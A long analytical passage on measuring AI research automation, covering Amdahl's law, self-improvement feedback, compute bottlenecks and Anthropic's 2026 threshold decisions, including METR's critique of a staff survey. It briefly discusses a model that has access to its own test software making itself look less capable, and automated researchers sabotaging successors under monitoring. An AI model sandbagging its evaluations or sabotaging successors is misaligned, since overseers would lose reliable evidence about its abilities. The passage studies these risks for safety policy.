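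Evaluators could instead look at who allocates compute inside the companies. CSET suggests comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by AI systems with how much goes to those designed mainly by people. Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies track how they distribute compute. If a company let an AI system direct a large share of its chips and the research went well, this would be much better evidence than a task score. But the evidence would come late, because the company would already have handed the decision to the AI system.

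### Why a large gain on one stage yields a modest gain overall

A high score often means that an AI system can do one stage of research very quickly. Amdahl's law, the speed-up formula used earlier, gives the effect on the whole project. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose that coding takes 50% of a project's time, choosing ideas takes 20%, and waiting for compute takes 30%. These shares are illustrative:

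| What becomes 100 times faster | Calculation | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 / (0.50 + 0.005) | About 2 times |
| Coding and choosing ideas | 1 / (0.30 + 0.007) | About 3.3 times |
| All three | 1 / 0.01 | 100 times |

Making coding ten times faster speeds the project up 1.8-fold. Making it another ten times faster raises this only to 2, and even instant coding would add almost nothing after that.

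Anthropic's training-code task shows how quickly a score can rise on one stage. The company gives each new Claude model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was achieving about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

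If these figures meant that the coding stage of the project above had become 3 times and then 52 times faster, the whole project's speed-up would have risen from 1.5 times to 1.96 times. A 17-fold increase in the score would have made the project only about 30% faster.

Even that reading is too generous, because the 52 measures how fast the finished program runs, not how fast anyone writes code. It also doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The company warns that the figure depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have presumably removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains Claude. The comparisons between models and with a skilled person are still strong evidence that Claude has become very good at optimising a program with a clear measure of success.

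Anthropic's own engineering has run into the problem Amdahl's law describes. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human code review became a bottleneck. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic believes both numbers overstate the real gain.

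It also argues that AI systems could speed up research greatly without ever acquiring good research taste, because most progress is incremental and choosing a direction may take less than 10% of the work. If it takes 5% and everything else becomes 100 times faster, research speeds up almost 17-fold. This fairly challenges the assumption that choosing ideas takes 20% of the time. But the argument covers only people's work and leaves out time spent waiting for chips. If waiting takes 30% of the total time and doesn't get shorter, research can speed up at most 3.3-fold, however little time people spend choosing a direction.

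The formula also assumes that a project keeps the same stages in the same proportions, so it could underestimate the speed-up at a company that reorganised its research around coding agents. Faster agents might write more efficient experiments, which would shorten the wait for compute. They might also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

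### Whether each round makes the next one faster

Suppose a company automates all of its AI research, and progress doubles in speed. The next improvements might be so much harder to find that progress slows again. In sustained self-improvement, AI systems keep producing better AI systems, and progress does not stall.

Researchers describe this with a parameter, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality here means how much an AI system can do with a given amount of compute. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for the software to become twice as good.

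When AI systems do all the research and compute is fixed, better software also means a more productive research workforce. One doubling of software quality requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. But the software is twice as good by then, so the workforce does research twice as fast. Each doubling takes

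2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four go as follows:

| *r* | Time relative to the last doubling | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0, 4.8 | 40 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 | 119 months |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *r* stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall or something else would have to run short. The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate some of each other's work, the doubling times change more gradually, but progress still accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

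Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, if *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill's ranges include values both above and below 1, and they call their measures of research effort and its results very imperfect.

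A benchmark that scores a single round of improvement can't measure *r* on its own. In Anthropic's task, every model begins with the same slow program, so Mythos Preview didn't have to improve on code that Opus 4 had already made three times faster. In real self-improvement, each system would start with its predecessor's best work, which would already include the easiest gains. To estimate *r*, evaluators need to see how much further effort the next gain takes. One round would be enough only if they knew how much research had come before it and assumed that *r* never changes.

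*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may quickly pick all the fruit within its reach and then contribute little. Some kinds of improvement also offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency, which nobody can make more than twice as fast. They expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" as agents use up the gains in the parts of the work that suit them.

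A benchmark also leaves out the feedback from a better program to a better AI researcher, since the program that Claude speeds up doesn't train the next Claude. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this feedback with a gain, a delay and rising difficulty of further progress, and allows that only part of the potential gain may survive the full development process. The delay could be substantial, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, although companies can also improve a model after its main training run.

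### Two kinds of progress

If software quality is measured by a single number, many weak researchers are equivalent to one excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

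Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1:

| | Central estimate of *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
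| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

In Tadepalli's simulations, self-sustaining acceleration occurred 49% of the time, and efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of cases. The capability estimate combines the growth of METR's time horizons across many models with assumptions about how long research tasks take people. Benchmarks can therefore inform the estimate, but a high score for one model doesn't show the trend it relies on.

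Task scores are also less informative about the rate of efficiency progress, the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

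### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute

Tadepalli counts the compute that runs automated researchers but leaves out the compute their experiments need, as do the doubling times above. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company with millions of automated researchers might have most of them waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can substitute for compute, using the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, extra researchers help less and less until the company gets more compute.

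Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and the companies used more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu used the size of this shift to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. A unit of compute became cheaper, but each experiment near the frontier needed so much more compute that its price rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

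The following illustration shows how much depends on the choice. It gives researchers and compute equal weight, multiplies research labour by 100 and leaves compute unchanged:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 35 times |
| 0.5 | About 2 times |
| 0 | None |

The data are too weak to decide between them. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate at the start of this section implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, and a constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the result. But if the ratio changed over the years, both elasticities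 could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong.

An ordinary benchmark gives every agent the same compute, so it can't show how far research labour can substitute for compute. To measure this, evaluators would have to vary labour and compute separately and compare the results.

### How strong the feedback is now

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues combined the available evidence into a rough test of whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. Both Whitfill and Wu are among the nine economists who wrote it. Progress counts as self-sustaining if it keeps accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

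- **The return to research**, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of AI capability on research effort**, which is the proportional increase in effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability**, which they estimate at 6.5 on the same scale.

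The unknown quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to produce that gain.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true figure is about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added ln(4)/16, or about 9%. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the true figure is probably lower. Staff later told METR that they were about 12 times as productive. Even a 12-fold gain would average at least 15% a point only if their model scored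 no more than about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it presumably scores higher than that.

This suggests that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, but the conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If research effort still triples each year, putting those estimates into their formula gives very different thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
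|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, the 9% would be more than enough. But research effort could be growing much faster than threefold, in which case the return to research is lower and each point has to add more. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

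The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration a very loose first draft and say that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. A benchmark can't measure that effect, even if it shows that a model is more capable.

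Self-sustaining progress might also remain narrow. Agents could keep improving algorithms, mathematics and other work with easily checked results, while slow data collection limits progress elsewhere. In that case, a rising score on research tasks would overstate how much AI had improved in general.

### Why new data may not settle the disagreement

CSET's report describes four pictures of automation behind the disagreement among experts at its July 2025 workshop:

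- **Explosion.** AI systems do a growing share of the research, and the faster progress removes each bottleneck soon after it appears.
- **Fizzle.** AI systems also do a growing share of the research, but each improvement leads to too little further progress, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI systems automate some activities completely, and the rest limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

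A rapid rise on a benchmark like Anthropic's training-code task fits all four. Someone who expects an explosion can argue that agents will soon do the remaining work just as well. If you expect progress to level off, you can argue that agents have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and are only getting to the next obstacle sooner. A poor score doesn't settle the dispute either. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could blame a lack of general intelligence and the other a lack of good software tools.

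CSET is right that evidence of this kind will rarely change anyone's mind. Experiments that vary the inputs to research are more promising, because people with different views should predict different results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, and a company could use AI labour to reduce the cost. The view that compute is the bottleneck would be harder to defend if ten times the labour on the same chips produced much faster progress, and an explosion from software alone would be harder to expect if progress barely sped up. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

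Such experiments would still measure conditions only at one time and at the scale the company could afford. A bottleneck might appear only after agents had automated much more of the work, or a better way to extrapolate from small experiments might remove an existing one. So the company would have to repeat the experiments as its models and methods changed.

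## What follows when a score is too high to rule out and too weak to rule in

By early 2026 the leading models scored above the cut-offs on most of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out automated research. None of those tests could show that a model had reached a capability threshold, so the scores could not settle whether one had. The company still had to decide whether to release each model, and with which safeguards.

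### What saturation takes away

AI companies used to justify releases partly by how badly their models did on tests. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR describes this as an implicit reliance on low scores. The reasoning is that a model that fails a biology quiz can't be much help with a bioweapon. This works only while models keep failing, and they may not fail for much longer. LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts achieved with internet access.

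Transformer points out that when a model saturates a test, its developer needs another way to show that the model isn't dangerous, although the saturated test doesn't show that it is. The developer is then no better informed than if it had never run the test. It may be in a worse position than a few years ago, because models have improved and a new one is probably more likely to be dangerous.

Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Opus 4.6 show how a developer can plan for scores in the middle. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out the abilities that require its ASL-3 safeguards, a score above 80% as ruling them in, and anything in between as a reason to investigate further. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other. The model already had those safeguards, so the scores led to no change.

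There was only a lower cut-off for AI research, so a perfect score on Anthropic's second research suite would have had the same formal consequence as Opus 4.6's score of 0.6124.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Most of its automated tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey described earlier, in which 16 technical staff were asked whether, with better tools, the model had more than a 50% chance of replacing such a researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure in this one.

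Eleven thought this unlikely. After contacting the other five, Anthropic reported the result as none out of 16.

The staff also estimated that the model raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, meaning they got twice as much done. They saw two persistent weaknesses. The model couldn't manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities by itself, and it didn't understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs.

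Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would change its conclusion. It expected a model at the threshold to get many, across most or all areas of the company's work. One internal team wrote up the evidence and another criticised it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy made the decision.

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it called its case more tenuous than for any earlier model, placed itself in a "gray zone", and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also prepared a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. AI R&D-4 required such a report and ASL-3 security, which was already in place, so Anthropic took the required precautions even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

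Another weakness was that Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could have used this access to make itself look less capable. Anthropic found no sign of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 and didn't consider the risk significant, but it expects the problem to grow as teams accept more code that they don't fully understand.

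### METR's review of the survey

The same survey was the main evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and some other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with how the company had asked its staff:

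- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have put the chance at 40%, and the result would still have been none out of 16.
- The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its first line told staff that their answers would help to rule that level out or in. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.
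- Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR read summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that the company had applied strong pressure. Even so, people may feel less free to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

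METR also doubts that staff can judge such things reliably, based on its own trials of how AI affects developers' productivity. It is especially sceptical of guesses about how much more a model could do with better tools when people have only just begun to use it.

The sample was also small. Even if nobody in a random sample of 16 says yes, up to 17% of all staff might, at 95% confidence. In this survey, five of the 16 people (31%) gave a worrying answer at first.

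METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. The months of public use suggest that Anthropic's answer was right, but they came after the release, so they can't have justified it. A developer that waits for this kind of evidence will learn that a model was too dangerous to release only after releasing it.

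Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but let METR publish it without redactions. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

### Later decisions

Later in February Anthropic replaced the threshold. The current one is met if models could replace the company's entire research staff or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 met neither condition, for the same two reasons it gave for Claude Mythos 5. It observed no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

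By then Anthropic no longer relied on its automated research tasks. Opus 5 passed all but two of them. It failed the harder version of a forecasting task that both Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 had passed. If automated research required forecasting, this failure would have ruled it out for Opus 5 but not for Opus 4.7, although Opus 5 was the stronger model overall.

The most important evidence about whether Opus 5 could replace researchers was Anthropic's everyday experience with it. The company had used the model extensively in its own work before the release and found that it didn't seem close to replacing them. This evidence is even less structured than the survey, since Anthropic doesn't report how many people agreed or how confident they were. It also addresses an easier question than the one Anthropic had asked about Opus 4.6, which was whether the model could replace a junior researcher.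 A model could do that and still be far from replacing senior researchers.

To judge the pace of progress, Anthropic first looked at its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Both were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic saw no acceleration beyond what it had already noticed with Mythos Preview. A single score is weak evidence of whether progress has sped up. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3, so it is about nine points wide. At the earlier rate of about 16 points a year, six months of doubled progress would add only eight extra points.

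Anthropic also measures internally how much AI speeds up its work, but keeps most of these measures private for competitive reasons. It reports that they showed a meaningful acceleration, mainly in engineering rather than research judgement, but less than a doubling of overall progress. They also showed no jump in how much staff used AI when Opus 5 arrived. The company would have expected a jump if the model were a much more capable researcher.

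METR's later assessment provides a check on this finding. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate, which agrees with what Anthropic said in July. But at the upper end of METR's interval, 2.8 times, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 2.4 times the old rate. The July finding was therefore a reasonable best estimate, but it did not rule out a doubling with high confidence.

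| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic assessed | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher | Survey of 16 staff | Below the threshold, but in a "gray zone" |
| July | Whether Opus 5 could replace all researchers | Everyday use | Not close |
| July | Whether progress had doubled because of AI | Capability index and internal measures | Not observed |
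| November | Whether Mythos 5.2 could replace all researchers | Company's stated judgement | Not close |
| November | Whether progress had doubled or would double because of AI | Overall rate of progress and expected future models | Threshold met |

The policy's wording partly explains how the answer on pace could change within four months. The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. In July the company gave reasons only for thinking it had not observed one. In November it relied partly on what it expected, and no benchmark result ruled the danger in.

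Other developers could have reached different conclusions from the same evidence. Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate is far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, but it arguably counts as "substantially" faster, which is Google DeepMind's only requirement for the pace. When OpenAI found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High level for self-improvement, it was answering a different question from the one Anthropic asked about Opus 4.6, so the two findings don't show that the companies were equally far from dangerous research automation.

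### What could replace the benchmarks

The survey would be easy to improve. METR recommends offering an answer such as "less than 1%", or letting staff write any percentage. It also recommends more respondents, neutral wording, and a record of how long each person had used the model. These changes would make the answers more informative without making respondents better at estimating.

Chan and colleagues point out that self-reported gains can drift in either direction. People may overrate a tool because it is new, then underrate it once they expect more. If AI takes over a task so completely that researchers stop thinking of it as part of their job, the gain may disappear from their answers. The results also depend on who takes part. Anthropic's estimates for Opus 4.6 were lower than those from its earlier surveys of heavy users. Unusual answers may be the most useful. If two people say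 that a model can already do a junior researcher's job, the company can test the claim by giving the model that job for a week.

Chan and colleagues propose a controlled trial, which would avoid relying on people's impressions. It would give the same research tasks to people alone, AI systems alone, and people working with AI. If the AI systems do as well alone as with people, the people are adding nothing on those tasks, which is much more direct evidence of replacement than a benchmark score. If the mixed teams do better, people still contribute something. Their contribution depends on how the teams worked, since some people may review the AI's code while others work alongside it on a separate piece.

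Such trials are expensive because they take up skilled researchers' time. The choice of tasks can also determine the result, since well-defined tasks suit an AI working alone and ambiguous ones suit a mixed team. Human participants vary in skill, which makes it hard to compare one year's trial with the next. If a trial takes several months, the company may have already replaced the tested model by the time it ends.

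Longer projects can reveal differences that short tests miss. Anthropic gives an example from biology, where Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on most automated tests. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different settings. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after the model dropped the requirement to avoid the second target, and the other produced nothing. In both attempts, the model got stuck checking its own work.

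Three runs are too few to show how often this happens, and a better scaffold might have kept Opus 5 from getting stuck. Still, a similar project in AI research could be more informative than another short test that every model passes. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy likewise asked for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

Companies could also examine their own operations. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in all, some of which concern how well people oversee AI. These bear most directly on automation outside the laboratory:

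| What a company could track | What would suggest automation | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time writing code, more time directing and reviewing AI | Priorities may have changed for other reasons |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people doing the same research | Demand for people may rise until automation is nearly complete |
| Share of spending that goes on compute | Compute replacing salaries | Chips may have become scarcer or more expensive |
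| Compute needed for a given test score | Unusually large yearly reductions | The gain may come from larger training runs |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI recommendations that people adopt almost unchanged | Staff may understate how much they rely on AI |
| What AI may do without approval | Permission to take significant actions alone | Staff may approve everything without reading it |

The number of researchers is the easiest of these to misread. While some of the work still needs people, AI tools make each researcher more productive, so a company may want to hire more. A growing research staff is therefore weak evidence that automation is far off.

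No single measure in the table is reliable on its own, so Chan and colleagues recommend combining them. If AI takes part in more major decisions while reviewers also find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Because some of the figures would reveal a company's strategy, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public.

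### Whether a warning could come in time

Chan and colleagues class only two of the 14 metrics as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research: performance on research tests, and the trials that compare AI systems with people. Both have many of the weaknesses of benchmarks. Most of the company records are more convincing because they concern real work, but they change only after automation is under way.

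This problem is unavoidable for thresholds about the pace of progress, because nobody can observe several months of faster progress until those months have passed. METR could not estimate Anthropic's acceleration until a year after it began.

Permissions are a partial exception, because a company decides what an AI system may do before the system does it. For example, a company could require a full safety argument before letting a model start large training runs without a person's approval, whatever the model had scored on any test. This would catch a deliberate handover but not a gradual one, in which researchers stop checking the runs while keeping the formal right to approve each one.

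A forecast can also give a warning in time, and Anthropic's November decision was based partly on one. But forecasts of AI progress are rarely precise enough for high confidence, and outsiders can't check one that depends on unpublished results. None of these methods seems likely to rule in the danger with high confidence before it arrives, so developers will have to either begin stronger safeguards on weaker evidence or begin them late.

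### The dispute over the burden of proof

Critics of the Opus 4.6 decision think Anthropic put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agrees that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but argues that the process behind the decision is breaking down. Models pass the tests, the company surveys its staff, and its leaders then go by general impressions. He objects most to the 50% in the survey question. He argues that a developer can't rule out a danger just by showing that it is unlikely, and he would apply the stronger safeguards even at a probability of 10%. He also suspects that the follow-up conversations reminded staff how much depended on their answers.

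Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart proposed that developers justify the assumptions behind their tests. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Barnett says Anthropic would probably have had to halt development temporarily to keep to its original policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also quoted there, calls the process "objectively nuts" but has some sympathy for the company because almost nobody is pressing it or its competitors to do better.

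The critics are right that failing to rule a danger out doesn't make a model safe. Anthropic replies, also correctly, that passing a test was never meant to prove danger. It deliberately set the cut-off on its second suite low, so that a harmless model could pass. Treating a pass as proof would be affirming the consequent. But thezvi argues only that a pass leaves the question open, and that safeguards should apply while it is open.

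Anthropic already follows this rule for some biological risks. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and it applies the safeguards as though recent models can. For automated research, it took the precautions attached to AI R&D-4 while maintaining that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Because the required safeguards were largely in place, the dispute over Opus 4.6 was mostly about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Such a dispute would have mattered much more at the next level, AI R&D-5, which called for security against theft by states.

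Anthropic also argues that once the right safeguards are in place, it matters less exactly when a model crosses a threshold. This is reasonable if the safeguards fit the danger. In the Transformer article, Lawrence Chan expects safety arguments to shift from claiming that an AI system can't do harm to claiming that it can't do harm while people watch it closely. Close monitoring could catch an automated researcher that sabotages its successors. But it would do little to help governments keep up with research moving twice as fast, so a sabotage report addresses only part of the concern about automated research.

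The critics also complain that tests and thresholds change as models reach them. Anthropic stopped using its first research suite as evidence when models passed most of it, and it replaced the entry-level threshold in the same month that it found the threshold hard to rule out. It also changed a biology cut-off, for a trial in which experts used a model to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Anthropic had said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would be an important signal. After consulting experts, it lowered the number to 1.8, so a model has to be more helpful before it raises concern.

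None of these changes shows bad faith. Participants using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical failures, which is above both cut-offs. A saturated test does stop being useful, and Anthropic's current policy still calls for a sabotage argument under a separate threshold that less capable models can meet. But outsiders can't easily tell a justified change from a convenient one. While its models still fail a test, a developer could reduce suspicion by announcing what it will do once they pass and what evidence it will use in place of the test.

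### When to act without ruling anything in

Thezvi's 10% and the survey's 50% imply different views about the cost of a mistake. A decision rule makes those views explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a model has reached the threshold. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the cost of going without them when they were needed. Applying the safeguards has the lower expected cost if

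*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as *p* > 1/(1 + *L*/*C*). If a missed danger costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, safeguards are warranted whenever the probability is above 1/51, or about 2%.

With that ratio, the three tests from the earlier worked example, in which a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, lead to these decisions:

| Illustrative case | After a low score | After a high score |
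|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.2%: no safeguards | 11%: safeguards |
| Poor elicitation | 2.6%: safeguards | 8.4%: safeguards |
| Saturated test | 2.1%: safeguards | 5.1%: safeguards |

On the original test, a high score justifies safeguards even though the model is probably harmless. An 11% chance of danger is far too low to rule the danger in, but it is more than five times the chance needed to justify safeguards.

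The 5% is already above 2%, so safeguards are warranted before anyone runs a test. To be excused from them, the developer needs a low score on a good test. A saturated or badly elicited test can't justify an exemption, because the decision is the same whatever the score. Under this rule, a developer whose tests have saturated should apply the safeguards until it finds better evidence.

A good test greatly reduces losses even though most of its alarms are false. On the original test, 3,800 of the 4,290 high-scoring models in the example are harmless. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of 50, so a developer that follows the test has a total loss of 4,300, with 3,800 from false alarms and 500 from the ten dangerous models it misses. The total would be 9,500 if the developer applied safeguards to all 10,000 models and 25,000 if it applied them to none.

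The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and it should differ between safeguards. Cheap precautions are worth taking at a much lower probability than expensive ones:

| Safeguard | Illustrative cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a sabotage report | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| Tighter security | 50 times | 2% |
| Pausing development | 5 times | 17% |

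A model with an 11% chance of being dangerous would get the report and the tighter security, but the developer wouldn't pause. Under a single threshold, the model would be subject to either every measure or none.

The rule also assumes that the safeguards would prevent all of the harm. If they would prevent only half, the 2% rises to 1/26, or about 4%, and if they would prevent only a tenth, it rises to about 17%. This matters for automated research because safeguards that protect against sabotage or theft may do little to limit the speed of progress.

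Developers also need a usable estimate of *p*. A survey whose lowest option is "below 50%" can't show whether the probability is above or below 2%. METR's suggested option of "less than 1%" could show that it is below 2%, provided the people choosing it were well calibrated. Without such an estimate, the decision depends on the prior, so an evaluator whose prior is 5% should ask for safeguards and one whose prior is 0.5% should not.

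People may also disagree about *L* and *C*. A false alarm mostly hurts the company, through delays and lost sales, while a missed danger would mostly hurt the public. A company that counts only its own losses might put the ratio of *L* to *C* at 5 where the public would put it at 50, and so do nothing about a model with an 11% chance of being dangerous. Governments therefore have a reason to set the ratio themselves, or at least to require each developer to publish the ratio it uses and its estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous.
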